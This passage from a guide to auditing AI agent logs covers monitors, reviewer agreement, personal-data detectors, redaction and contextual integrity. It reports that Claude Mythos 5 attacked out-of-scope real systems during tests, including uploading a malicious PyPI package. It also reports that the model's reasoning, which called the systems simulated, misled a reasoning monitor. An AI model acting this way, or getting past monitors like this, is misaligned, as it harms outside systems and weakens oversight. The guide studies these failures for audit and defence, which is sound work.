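Anthropic also tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The filters that normally block misuse of its models for cyberattacks would have stopped all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before Claude had done much, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. Anthropic doesn't use these filters in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much there. Reviewers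 therefore have to weigh a monitor's success on known violations against how often it flags acceptable runs.

Another monitor, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, missed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

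Another experiment suggests a way to reduce this problem. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. A reviewer could have the judge first read the tool calls and results without the reasoning, then read the full transcript, and send any run with conflicting verdicts to a person. Anthropic tested copies of the model rather than a judge, so this method would need its own test with planted positives.

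### Reading the flagged cases

Human reviewers decide which flags are real, and they can also be wrong. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have, and the company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A simple safeguard is to require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check some of the dismissals. Reviewers who have just seen fifty false alarms may expect the next flag to be false too, so it helps to mix in planted cases.

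To find out whether a criterion is clear, two people can apply it to the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they each read 200 transcripts and mark 20 as violations, but only 10 of their choices are the same. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each marked 20 at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

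κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.44, the readers should probably discuss the 20 transcripts they disagreed on and rewrite the criterion. Until people can apply it consistently, there is no reliable standard for measuring the judge.

Reviewers can then compare the judge's answers with the answers people agreed on. They should repeat the comparison whenever the judge model or its instructions change, because the change itself may cause an apparent rise in violations. Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify text in its September study and could not check every answer by hand. It places more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates from a single classifier. Similarly, a company that audits its agents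 every month can rely more on a trend measured with an unchanged judge than on any one month's rate.

### Tracing causes

A confirmed violation usually has causes outside the line where it appears. The clinic's agent had the diagnosis only because the database tool returned too much data. Knowing this, the reviewers can search for every run in which the tool returned a diagnosis and the agent then emailed an outside address.

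An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is not enough to establish what caused it. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It reached this view partly because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were simulated. In September, the company said it should not have drawn such confident conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

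By then, Anthropic had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with different evidence. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading its package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Believing it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation for the upload, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it had acted recklessly.

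Reruns can also show whether a proposed fix is likely to work. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when it came right before the action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A single warning at the start of an agent's instructions may therefore no longer work a thousand actions later.

### Reporting and retesting

A useful report lets readers judge what the review could have missed. It includes the criteria, the routes and the period, and identifies which transcripts the reviewers left out. It also lists the number of transcripts at each stage, the measured recall with its uncertainty interval, and the number of cases that the reviewers could not settle from the log.

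Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained about gaps of this kind in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs could have shown the internet connections, whatever Claude wrote about them.

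The report should also state how long each violation went unnoticed. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, while the January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Waiting for complaints would have been a poor substitute for reading the logs, because none of the affected organisations reported the activity. The two that Anthropic could reach had not detected it when they were notified on 27 July.

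After the fixes, reviewers repeat the search on new transcripts with the same criteria and a comparable set of planted positives. If the clinic finds no leaks in 300 randomly chosen email runs after correcting its database tool, it can report that the leak rate is probably below 1%, but not yet that the leaks have stopped.

Anthropic retested its models in a simulated version of the faulty test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, down from 82% for Mythos 5. These rates are probably too high, because the automated tester tried to provoke such behaviour. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment before the tool call runs. In October, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations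 until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches the kind of behaviour it had just reported.

### What carries over to production

Most of the transcripts in these reviews came from evaluations and training, so the rates don't apply to agents that serve customers. The models in the four break-ins ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, and they had instructions to attack something. Cybersecurity tests also reward persistence and run many thousands of times, which makes this kind of behaviour unusually likely. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use.

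The problems with the reviews themselves are more general. A customer-service company can also overlook a log store, sample too few transcripts to find a rare violation, or rely on a judge that accepts the agent's account of events. The sampling and base-rate calculations are the same for any kind of transcript.

Production logs are harder to review than test transcripts in other respects. A customer's request may not make clear what the agent had permission to do, whereas a test has a known task and, if carefully designed, a stated boundary. Production logs may also lack the content that developers can usually keep in full for their tests. Rerunning a customer's conversation with altered evidence also means using that person's data for a new purpose.

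The review also creates more copies of personal data. At the clinic, a judge model hosted by another company would receive Ana Reyes's diagnosis with the rest of her transcript, so the clinic would need to check that its contracts and privacy rules allow this. The clinic could reduce the exposure by using an ordinary program, which needs no message text, to check for missing filter verdicts, and by sending the judge only the 2,000 runs that contain an outgoing email.

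## How is personal data found in logs, and how much is missed?

A detector is a program that reads text and marks the stretches it classifies as personal data or secrets. Each marked stretch is called a span and has a type, such as "name" or "phone number". Reviewers can use the spans to choose which transcripts to read, and other software can redact them (remove or replace the text). The best detectors find more than 95% of the personal data in tidy test documents. They often find much less in real records, and even a detector that rarely misses an item can still miss some in a transcript that holds dozens.

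### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the shape of a string. The pattern "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" matches a US social security number, but it also matches a part number of the same shape. For some kinds of number, a detector can reduce these false alarms with a checksum, an arithmetic test that every valid number passes.

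Payment cards use the Luhn test. Working from the right, the program doubles every second digit, starting with the last but one. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, it subtracts 9. It then adds everything up, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Here is the test on 4012 8888 8888 1881, a number that payment companies publish for trying out their software:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
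| Card number | 4 0 1 2 | 8 8 8 8 | 8 8 8 8 | 1 8 8 1 |
| After doubling | 8 0 2 2 | 7 8 7 8 | 7 8 7 8 | 2 8 7 1 |
| Sum of the group | 12 | 30 | 30 | 18 |

The total is 90, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2 instead of 1, the total would be 91 and the number would fail. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a random string of digits has a one in ten chance of passing.

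Logs are full of long numbers, and some pass the Luhn test for card numbers by chance. A timestamp in microseconds has 16 digits, the same as most cards, and about one in ten would pass. Checking the first digit removes these timestamps, because current ones start with 1 and Visa numbers start with 4. Order numbers and tracking numbers are harder to exclude.

The Luhn checksum can also cause misses. It was designed to catch typing errors, so it rejects any card number with one wrong digit. If transcription software mishears one digit of a 16-digit card number that a caller reads out, the detector will ignore the string, even though the other 15 digits are correct. Anyone who finds that string can use the same checksum to narrow the real number down to 16 candidates, because only one replacement digit at each position produces a valid number.

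Many secrets are easy to match because the companies that issue them give them fixed prefixes. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the documentation for a product that records agent runs, lists patterns for keys from Amazon, GitHub, Slack, OpenAI and others. A password has no fixed format, so the product also looks for assignments such as "PASSWORD=" and "API_KEY=" and redacts what follows. A password that an agent mentions in an ordinary sentence would match neither kind of pattern.

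### Names, places and Presidio

Names have no fixed format. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to identify words that refer to people, places and organisations. The model uses both the word itself and the words around it, so it may recognise an unfamiliar surname after "Dr".

Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, combines named-entity recognition with pattern matching. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes recognizers that each look for one or more types of personal data. Some use regular expressions and checksums, and others use a named-entity model, by default one from the spaCy library. Each result has a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score. Presidio can raise the score when a related word is nearby, such as "phone" before a ten-digit number. Users set a minimum score, and Presidio discards results below it.

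These settings greatly affect what Presidio finds. Equalify, a University of Illinois Chicago project that checks course materials with Presidio, sets the threshold at 0.85 and turns off detection of names, dates and places. Its developers found that those recognizers often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. This may be sensible for course materials, but a clinic that copied the configuration would miss every patient's name. An auditor who learns that a company ran Presidio on its logs should therefore ask for the configuration.

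Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested how well tools detect personal data in messy text in *Mind the Gap*. They generated 100 well-formed sentences and 560 messy ones, with typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations or mixed languages, and ran them through spaCy, Presidio and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Presidio found every social security number and IP address in both sets. Its recall for card numbers fell from 90% on the well-formed sentences to 70% on the messy ones, because numbers with odd spacing didn't match its search pattern. It also missed email addresses written out in words, such as "eugenewalker at example dot com".

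All three tools were much worse at finding place names. Each found only about 46% of them in the messy text, compared with 73% for spaCy and Presidio and 94% for Qwen in the clean text. The 46% figure overstates the exposure, though, because Qwen often included the city in a longer span that it labelled as an address, and the test counted the city as missed because the type was wrong. A redaction program would still have hidden it. The same applies to the many card numbers that Qwen labelled as social security numbers.

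Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running several kinds of detector on the same text and combining their results, so that an item is missed only if every detector misses it. This should help with card numbers and names, where the tools failed on different inputs, but it would help less with unusual town names, which both spaCy and Presidio missed. Combining the results also combines the detectors' false alarms.

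### Token classifiers and OpenAI Privacy Filter

A token classifier labels each token, or word fragment, in a text. Many named-entity models work this way, and developers have also trained classifiers specifically for personal data. One example is OpenAI Privacy Filter, released on 22 April 2026, whose model card describes the mechanism in detail. Anyone can download the model and run it on a laptop, so an organisation can scan its logs without sending them to another company.

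According to OpenAI (2026), the filter started as a small language model that predicted the next token. Its developers replaced the output layer with one that scores labels and let the model use the text on both sides of each token. They then trained it on annotated public text and synthetic examples.

The filter has eight categories: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. It also marks where each span starts and stops, so each category has four labels, for tokens that begin a span, lie inside it, end it, or form a span by themselves. One more label covers text outside any span, which makes 33 in total.

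Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the filter gives these scores to the two tokens of a patient's name (the numbers are invented, and the labels are the ones for a private person):

| Token | Begins a name | Ends a name | Is a whole name | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reyes | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

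The highest-scoring labels are "begins a name" for Ana and "is a whole name" for Reyes. These can't go together, because a name that begins at one word has to end at a later one. The filter therefore compares the scores of complete, valid label sequences. "Begins, ends" scores 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, while two separate whole names score 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so the filter marks "Ana Reyes" as one name. It finds the best sequence with the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text and, at each step, keeps only the best-scoring sequence ending in each possible label. This way, it doesn't have to score every combination.

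The full calculation also includes a score for each step from one label to the next. Six settings adjust these scores, and users can raise recall but lower precision by making it easier to start a span. Suppose an uncommon surname scores 0.40 as a whole name and 0.60 as ordinary text. By default, the filter does not mark it. If a user doubles the weight on starting a span, the name score rises to 0.80 and the filter marks the surname. The same change would also mark the word "please" if it scored 0.35 as a name and 0.65 as ordinary text, because its name score would rise to 0.70.

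### Language models with a written policy

A token classifier's categories are fixed until someone retrains it. None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers diagnoses. In the clinic's email to the insurer, the filter would probably mark Ana Reyes's name and policy number, which the insurer needed, but not "epilepsy follow-up".

A judge model can work from a policy in ordinary language, such as "mark any diagnosis, medication or date of birth", so the clinic can change the policy by editing a sentence. Grafana offers a judge of this kind, which also looks for combinations of details that identify someone and for addresses that people describe in words. It requires an extra model call for each request it checks.

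Language models that search for personal data fail in ways that pattern matching does not. In the test by Zafar and Nowaczyk, Qwen gave 14 answers that the software couldn't read, and it returned an empty list for some chatty messages that contained names and email addresses. Software should record an unreadable answer as a failed scan and run the scan again, rather than report that no personal data was found.

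A model asked to return a redacted copy may also alter the text. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, found that one small model, Gemma-7b-IT, invented injuries and added treatment advice to hospital records. Such changes would seriously compromise an audit log. A safer method is to ask the model to list the exact strings that contain personal data and have an ordinary program find them in the original. If the program can't find a string, the model has made a mistake.

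The models in these tests are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The same kinds of failure are still worth checking for in any model.

### What the benchmark scores measure

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on three public datasets. PII-Masking-300k contains synthetic texts in six languages, CredData contains program code with passwords and keys, and SPY contains synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. The scores below are calculated per token. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

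| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, original labels | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| CredData, original labels | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| CredData, corrected labels | 75.0% | 96.5% | 84.4% |
| SPY, before further training | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| SPY, after training on a tenth of its training data | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

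The correction of PII-Masking-300k mainly addressed the filter's apparent false positives. The "original" labels had already been through a rule-based clean-up. A language model then reviewed spans that the filter had marked but the dataset had not, and judged that about 10,000 of them were personal data that the dataset's makers had overlooked. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. No longer counting those spans as false positives raised precision. The company tried the same for items that the filter had apparently missed, but the model agreed with people only 85% of the time, so the company left those labels unchanged. This was reasonable, but it means the corrected figures add little information about recall, which matters most when a miss exposes someone.

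The SPY results show how much a score depends on the dataset's definition of personal data. SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so when the filter marked another person's name, the test counted it as a false alarm. This partly explains the 41% precision. The dataset also contains unusual kinds of account number, which lowered recall.

Scoring by token is also more lenient than scoring by span. If a detector marks nine of the ten tokens in an address, it scores 90% on tokens but has not found the exact span. On CredData, the filter's F1 is 84% by token and 62% by span. Part of that gap is harmless disagreement about where a password starts, but a missed token can also leave personal data, such as a house number, undetected.

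In an outside test scored on exact spans throughout, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 datasets. On a sample from PII-Masking-300k, it reached an F1 of 0.855, below the 0.926 that OpenAI reports for spans but above the 0.431 for Presidio with its default settings. On the medical part of SPY, the filter found 82% of the items, but only 32% of its marks were correct. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, found 95% of them.

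The two evaluations seem to conflict most over languages. On synthetic text that OpenAI generated in 13 further languages, the filter's recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese, with 89% for Russian. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.03 for names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi. Those names came from encyclopedic text, where many of the people are presumably public figures, and the filter is trained to mark private individuals. That would explain why even English scored only 0.40, but not why Ukrainian scored so much lower than English. An organisation with logs in Cyrillic or Arabic script should therefore test the filter on its own text before relying on either set of figures.

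Disguised data was also harder to find. In OpenAI's tests, recall was 67% when the text spelled out digits as words and 63% when extra spaces broke up an item. Recall stayed at 98% for email addresses written with "at" and "dot", which Presidio's patterns had missed, but only 56% of what the filter marked in that test was correct.

According to the model card, the filter may miss uncommon or regional names, initials, and secrets in new or project-specific formats. It may also redact public organisations, sample keys and random-looking strings that only resemble secrets. The company warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity, and advises extra caution and human review in medical, legal and financial work.

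### Tests on real records

Detectors trained on synthetic text tend to do better on synthetic benchmarks. Tonic.ai, which sells a competing detector called Textual, tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on more than 500 real documents: call-centre transcripts, medical notes, contracts and web pages. According to *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), the filter found 38% of the personal data in the medical notes and 10% in the web pages. Its F1 scores for the four document types ranged from 0.18 to 0.65, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for Textual. Its typical misses in the call transcripts included a card that the agent described as "a Visa ending in 4427".

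The company had an interest in the result, and Textual probably had an advantage because the company had trained it on the same kinds of document under its own labelling rules. The comparison between the two products is therefore weak evidence. The low recall is harder to dismiss, because only an extremely biased choice of labels could turn 98% into 38%. After further training on 2,000 of the company's labelled documents, the filter matched Textual on medical notes, but it was still 4 to 7 points behind on contracts and call transcripts after 10,000.

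The company also tried the recall settings on four short examples containing 15 items. At the most aggressive setting, the filter found 14 of them, but it marked five times as much text and labelled "our", "please" and "wholesale" as people's names.

Tonic.ai found that the filter marks too little by default, while Uppala found that it marks too much on most datasets. Both can be right, because the balance depends on the text. In the English financial documents that Uppala tested, for example, recall was only 49%. Published figures therefore cannot replace a test on a few hundred transcripts from the organisation's own logs, with labels that people have checked.

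Kuo and colleagues, academic researchers with no product in the comparison, tested older tools on 3,650 real records from a group of hospitals in England. Clinicians had marked 17,496 words in the records as identifying. The best tool, a Microsoft cloud service, found 95.0% of them, and GPT-4, with ten worked examples in its prompt, found 92.4%. When the researchers compared two clinicians' work, recall was 98.6%, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked a word. The human labels used to measure all these tools therefore also miss some identifying words.

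Local formats caused some of the largest failures. One tool, AnonCAT, found only 24% of the phone numbers because it didn't recognise the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. After training on local examples, it found 99%, but the share of names it found fell from 98% to 79%. Because fixing one kind of miss can increase others, a retrained detector needs to be tested again on every kind of personal data.

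Of the 6,901 name words in those records, 6,870 belonged to healthcare staff and only 31 to patients, so a tool could miss every patient's name and still find more than 99% of the name words. An organisation that cares about its customers' data should measure recall for customers separately.

### From items to transcripts

Recall per item makes a detector look safer than it is, because one miss can be enough to identify a person. If a detector finds each item with probability r, and its errors are independent, it finds all n items in a transcript with probability r^n. The chance of at least one miss is therefore 1 − r^n. With a recall of 97% and 20 items:

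1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 1 − 0.54 = 0.46

Nearly half of such transcripts would still contain something the detector should have found.

| Recall per item | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 97% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The detector would need a recall of about 99.95% to have only a 1% chance of missing any item in a transcript with 20 items of personal data. None of the tools above comes close to that overall, although patterns may reach it for data in rigid formats.

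Errors usually aren't independent. A detector that doesn't recognise a surname will often miss it every time it appears in similar text. In the extreme case, where the detector finds either everything in a transcript or nothing, only 3% of transcripts would contain a miss, but the detector would miss all the personal data in those. Assuming 20 items per transcript, the average is 0.6 missed items per transcript whether or not errors are independent, or 24,000 across the clinic's 40,000 runs in a quarter.

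*ClinFly*, a tool that translates and de-identifies medical reports, removed 443 of 449 identifying terms from 50 reports, a recall of 99% by term. But the six missed terms could have been in six different reports, so the failure rate by report could be as high as 12%. Three of the missed terms were the maiden name of a patient's mother. The other three were place names, which are far less revealing.

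Missed names are a bigger problem in agent logs because the same name may appear in the request, the tool call, the result and the final answer. If a redaction program hides 19 of 20 copies, the remaining one still identifies the patient. Once the detector has found "Ana Reyes" anywhere in a transcript, a second pass can find the other copies with an ordinary text search, which takes little compute.

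### What makes agent logs harder

Most detectors are trained on letters, articles and conversations, but much of an agent's transcript is data exchanged between programs. Personal data can also appear in places a reviewer might not think to scan. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, lists seven channels, including messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, the agents' stored memory, and system logs.

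**Nested data.** Tools usually exchange data as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Logging software often stores a whole structure as one string, as *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework for agents, does when it exports structured values. A redaction rule that deletes every field called "date_of_birth" would then miss a date of birth inside the text of a field called something like "result". JSON may also write "José" as "Jos\u00e9", which a name detector is unlikely to recognise. The scanner should therefore unpack such strings, repeatedly if necessary, before it searches them.

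**Whole records.** A single tool result, such as the patient record that the clinic's database returned, can easily supply the 20 items in the calculation above. Detectors also depend heavily on nearby labels, which such results may lack. OpenAI measured the filter's recall on simple English sentences with a label before the item ("my home landline number: ..."), after it, and with no label:

| Type | Label before | Label after | No label |
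|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

A JSON record puts the field name just before each value, which should help Privacy Filter label the value correctly. A CSV file names its columns only once, at the top, so later rows contain values without names. Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time, but each of its eight layers uses only the 128 tokens to either side, so a column name more than 1,024 tokens away from a value cannot affect its label. Copying the column names into each row before scanning would avoid this problem.

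**Encoded strings.** Programs often encode text before sending it. In a web address, the @ of an email address becomes %40. In Base64, a common way to represent data as plain characters, "Ana Reyes" becomes "QW5hIFJleWVz". Anyone can easily reverse either encoding, but a detector that looks for names won't find any in the encoded text.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 240 simulated data-processing jobs with invented customers, redacted the records in various ways, and then tried to work out which of 32 customers each job concerned. A program that undid common encodings and disguises identified the right customer in 225 of the 240 jobs after redaction with regular expressions, and in 202 after redaction with Presidio's default settings. Encoded email addresses in notifications, account numbers in tool arguments and unlabelled table rows all revealed customers'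 identities.

**Configuration files.** Coding agents read configuration files, which often hold live passwords. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The assignment patterns described above suit such files. Grafana applies these patterns to tool arguments, tool results and system prompts, but not to the model's own text, where they would cause too many false alarms. By default it doesn't scan users' messages, so a password that a user pastes into the chat goes into the log.

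Agents that operate a browser may save screenshots. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes sensitive company data exposed in these images. A text detector can't read screenshots directly. Microsoft's *Presidio* includes a module that extracts the text with character recognition before searching it, but the extraction step adds another source of error.

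### Before storage, at export or at display

An organisation can run a detector before it stores a log, when it exports a copy to someone else, or when a person opens a transcript. Redacting before storage gives the strongest protection, because a thief or a careless employee can't expose data that was never stored. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* describes processors that can delete or replace fields before records reach the store. Redacting at export protects the data from outside recipients, such as a software supplier investigating a fault. Redacting only at display leaves the original in the store, where authorised reviewers and anyone who breaks in can still read it.

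Whichever point an organisation chooses, it should test what the redaction covers. Grafana says it searches the model's text for high-confidence secrets, but it also lists all model-generated text as a gap. An administrator could check whether this text is redacted by having an agent print a fake key and looking for it in the log.

Early redaction can destroy evidence that auditors need. If software had removed the diagnosis from the clinic's log before storing it, the agent's email to the insurer would still have contained the diagnosis, but nobody could show that later.

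How much evidence survives depends on what replaces the removed text. A typed placeholder, such as [PERSON] or [DIAGNOSIS], shows what kind of data was removed. If an email to an insurer contains [DIAGNOSIS], the reviewer has good evidence of a possible leak without knowing the disease. Whether it was a leak depends on the purpose and the recipient, which no detector of this kind assesses. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* describes more informative placeholders, which replace names with relationships.

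Typed placeholders fail when the reviewer needs to know whether two items are the same. Suppose Ana Reyes asks for a confirmation and the database returns the record of another patient, Ana Ramos:

| Treatment | Name in the request | Name in the database result | Is the mix-up visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana Reyes | Ana Ramos | Yes |
| Typed placeholder | [PERSON] | [PERSON] | No |
| Keyed pseudonym | PERSON-7F3A | PERSON-C210 | Yes |

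A keyed pseudonym is a code that software calculates from a name or number and a secret key. The same input and key always give the same code, so a reviewer can tell people apart without learning who they are. An ordinary hash uses no key, and OpenTelemetry warns that it offers little protection when there are few possible inputs. If patient numbers have five digits, for example, anyone can hash all 100,000 of them and see which one matches the code in the log. Anyone with the key can do the same with keyed pseudonyms, so the people who read the logs should not have it.

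Xu and colleagues tested this trade-off. In 60 of their jobs, the software had processed some or all of the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program found all 60 faults in the raw logs and none in the logs redacted with regular expressions or by deleting fields. With keyed pseudonyms, it could again repair every fault, and the attack program that had identified 225 customers identified none. They had designed the pseudonyms to cover the formats the attack searched for, so other attacks might still identify customers. They achieved a similar result by leaving the names out and having trusted software note whether the records belonged to the customer in the request, a method that works well for questions someone thought of in advance.

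Some audits don't need the personal data in the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) studied how to work out which of several agents wrote each part of a conversation. It found that replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders showing the type of data made almost no difference to accuracy.

People can still be identified from logs that use pseudonyms. If an organisation uses one key for all its logs, a reader can link everything a patient did, and the pattern may identify the patient. A new key for each run makes this harder, but then a reviewer can't tell whether the same patient was affected twice. Numbers can identify people as well. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 jobs under each of the 15 redaction methods, until the researchers also removed the counts.

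The clinic could strip secrets before storage, since an auditor rarely needs the password itself and a typed placeholder shows that one was there. It could keep the full transcripts in a restricted store for a short period and give everyday reviewers a copy with keyed pseudonyms and typed placeholders for diagnoses. If a reviewer finds a suspicious email, someone with access to the restricted store can check the original before the clinic deletes it.

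## When does personal data in a log count as a leak?

In October 2026, the Associated Press reported that an AI agent had given a man's home address to a stranger (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*). Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had let Muse, a new agent from Meta, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale and sent the buyer Robb's address. Within a day, the buyer turned up outside Robb's home late at night, and Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming.

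A personal data detector would mark the address in Muse's message, but also the address in every delivery order and every pickup that a seller had approved. A buyer collecting a keyboard needs an address, so a reviewer has to know what Robb had allowed to decide whether Muse's message was a leak.

### What Robb had authorised

When Robb first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, where he had shared his pickup address, he chose "always allow". He assumed Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

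The screenshots that Robb posted couldn't show whether Muse had overstepped its permission or done exactly what the permission allowed, two possibilities that Sood raised in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026). David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, responded that Meta's checks of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Meta then examined Robb's case. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Singleton said the review found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. That fits what Robb told the Associated Press.

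A reviewer with access to Muse's logs would want these records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Permission | The wording of the prompt, Robb's choice, the date, and the actions it covered |
| Robb's instructions | Any limits he had set on prices, pickups or sharing his address |
| Source of the address | Whether Muse took it from the profile, a template or a chat |
| Buyer's messages | Whether the buyer had made an offer and asked for the address |
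| Tool call that sent the address | The exact text, the recipient's account and the time |
| Requests for approval | Whether Muse asked Robb to confirm the pickup, and what he answered |

The wording of the prompt is the easiest of these to lose. An entry that reads "Marketplace messages: always allow" proves that Robb chose an option, but not that the prompt mentioned his address. The log should therefore store the text of the prompt, or a version number that identifies it.

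Other complaints about Muse would be easier to resolve from logs. For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price. Meta acknowledged this error, and anyone with the minimum and the message could confirm it. Jason Aten, a magazine columnist, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta says this requires two settings that users must turn on themselves. A dated record of Aten's settings could show which account is correct. In the dispute over Robb's click, the two sides seem to agree on what Muse did and what he clicked, but not on whether the click was enough.

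### The five parameters of contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps to locate such disagreements. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its context, such as medicine, banking or friendship. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

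Describing a flow requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transfer. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, a person may share information in confidence, consent to its release, or be required by law to disclose it.

In Robb's case, the sender was Robb through his agent, the recipient was the buyer, the subject was Robb, and the type was a home address. Only the condition is in dispute. As Meta applied the permission, Muse could include the address in its Marketplace replies, but Robb expected it to do so only after he had approved the pickup.

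The clinic's email to the insurer fails on a different parameter. Ana Reyes asked the clinic's agent to confirm her Friday appointment, and the agent included "epilepsy follow-up" in the confirmation.

| Parameter | In the clinic's email | A change that would alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic, through its agent | If Reyes had sent the diagnosis herself, the clinic would not have leaked it |
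| Recipient | The insurer's claims department | If the email had gone to her employer, even the appointment time would have been a leak |
| Subject | Ana Reyes | If the details had been Ana Ramos's, the whole email would have been a leak |
| Type | Name, policy number, appointment time and diagnosis | Without the diagnosis, the email would have been proper |
| Condition | Reyes asked the clinic to confirm an appointment | If she had asked it to send the diagnosis for a claim, the email would have been proper |

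A reviewer needs more than the outgoing email to fill in this table. The email contains the recipient and the types of information, but the condition comes from Reyes's request at the start of the run. To check the subject, the reviewer has to compare the policy number with the patient record that the database returned.

The same questions apply to data flows that look internal. When the database returned Reyes's entire record to the agent, the record may also have gone to the company that hosts the agent's model. That company is also a recipient, though a transcript may not name it. The clinic's contract with the company may allow the transfer, so the reviewer needs to check the contract as well as the log.

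Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms, so a program that checks data flows automatically must get them elsewhere. One obvious source is a company's published privacy policy.

### AudAgent: checking an agent against a privacy policy

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that checks an agent's actions against a written privacy policy while the agent is running. It is for people who run the agent's control software on their own computer while the model and some of the tools run elsewhere. AudAgent reads the web traffic between the computer and these remote services, including each prompt, tool call and response that leaves or enters the computer.

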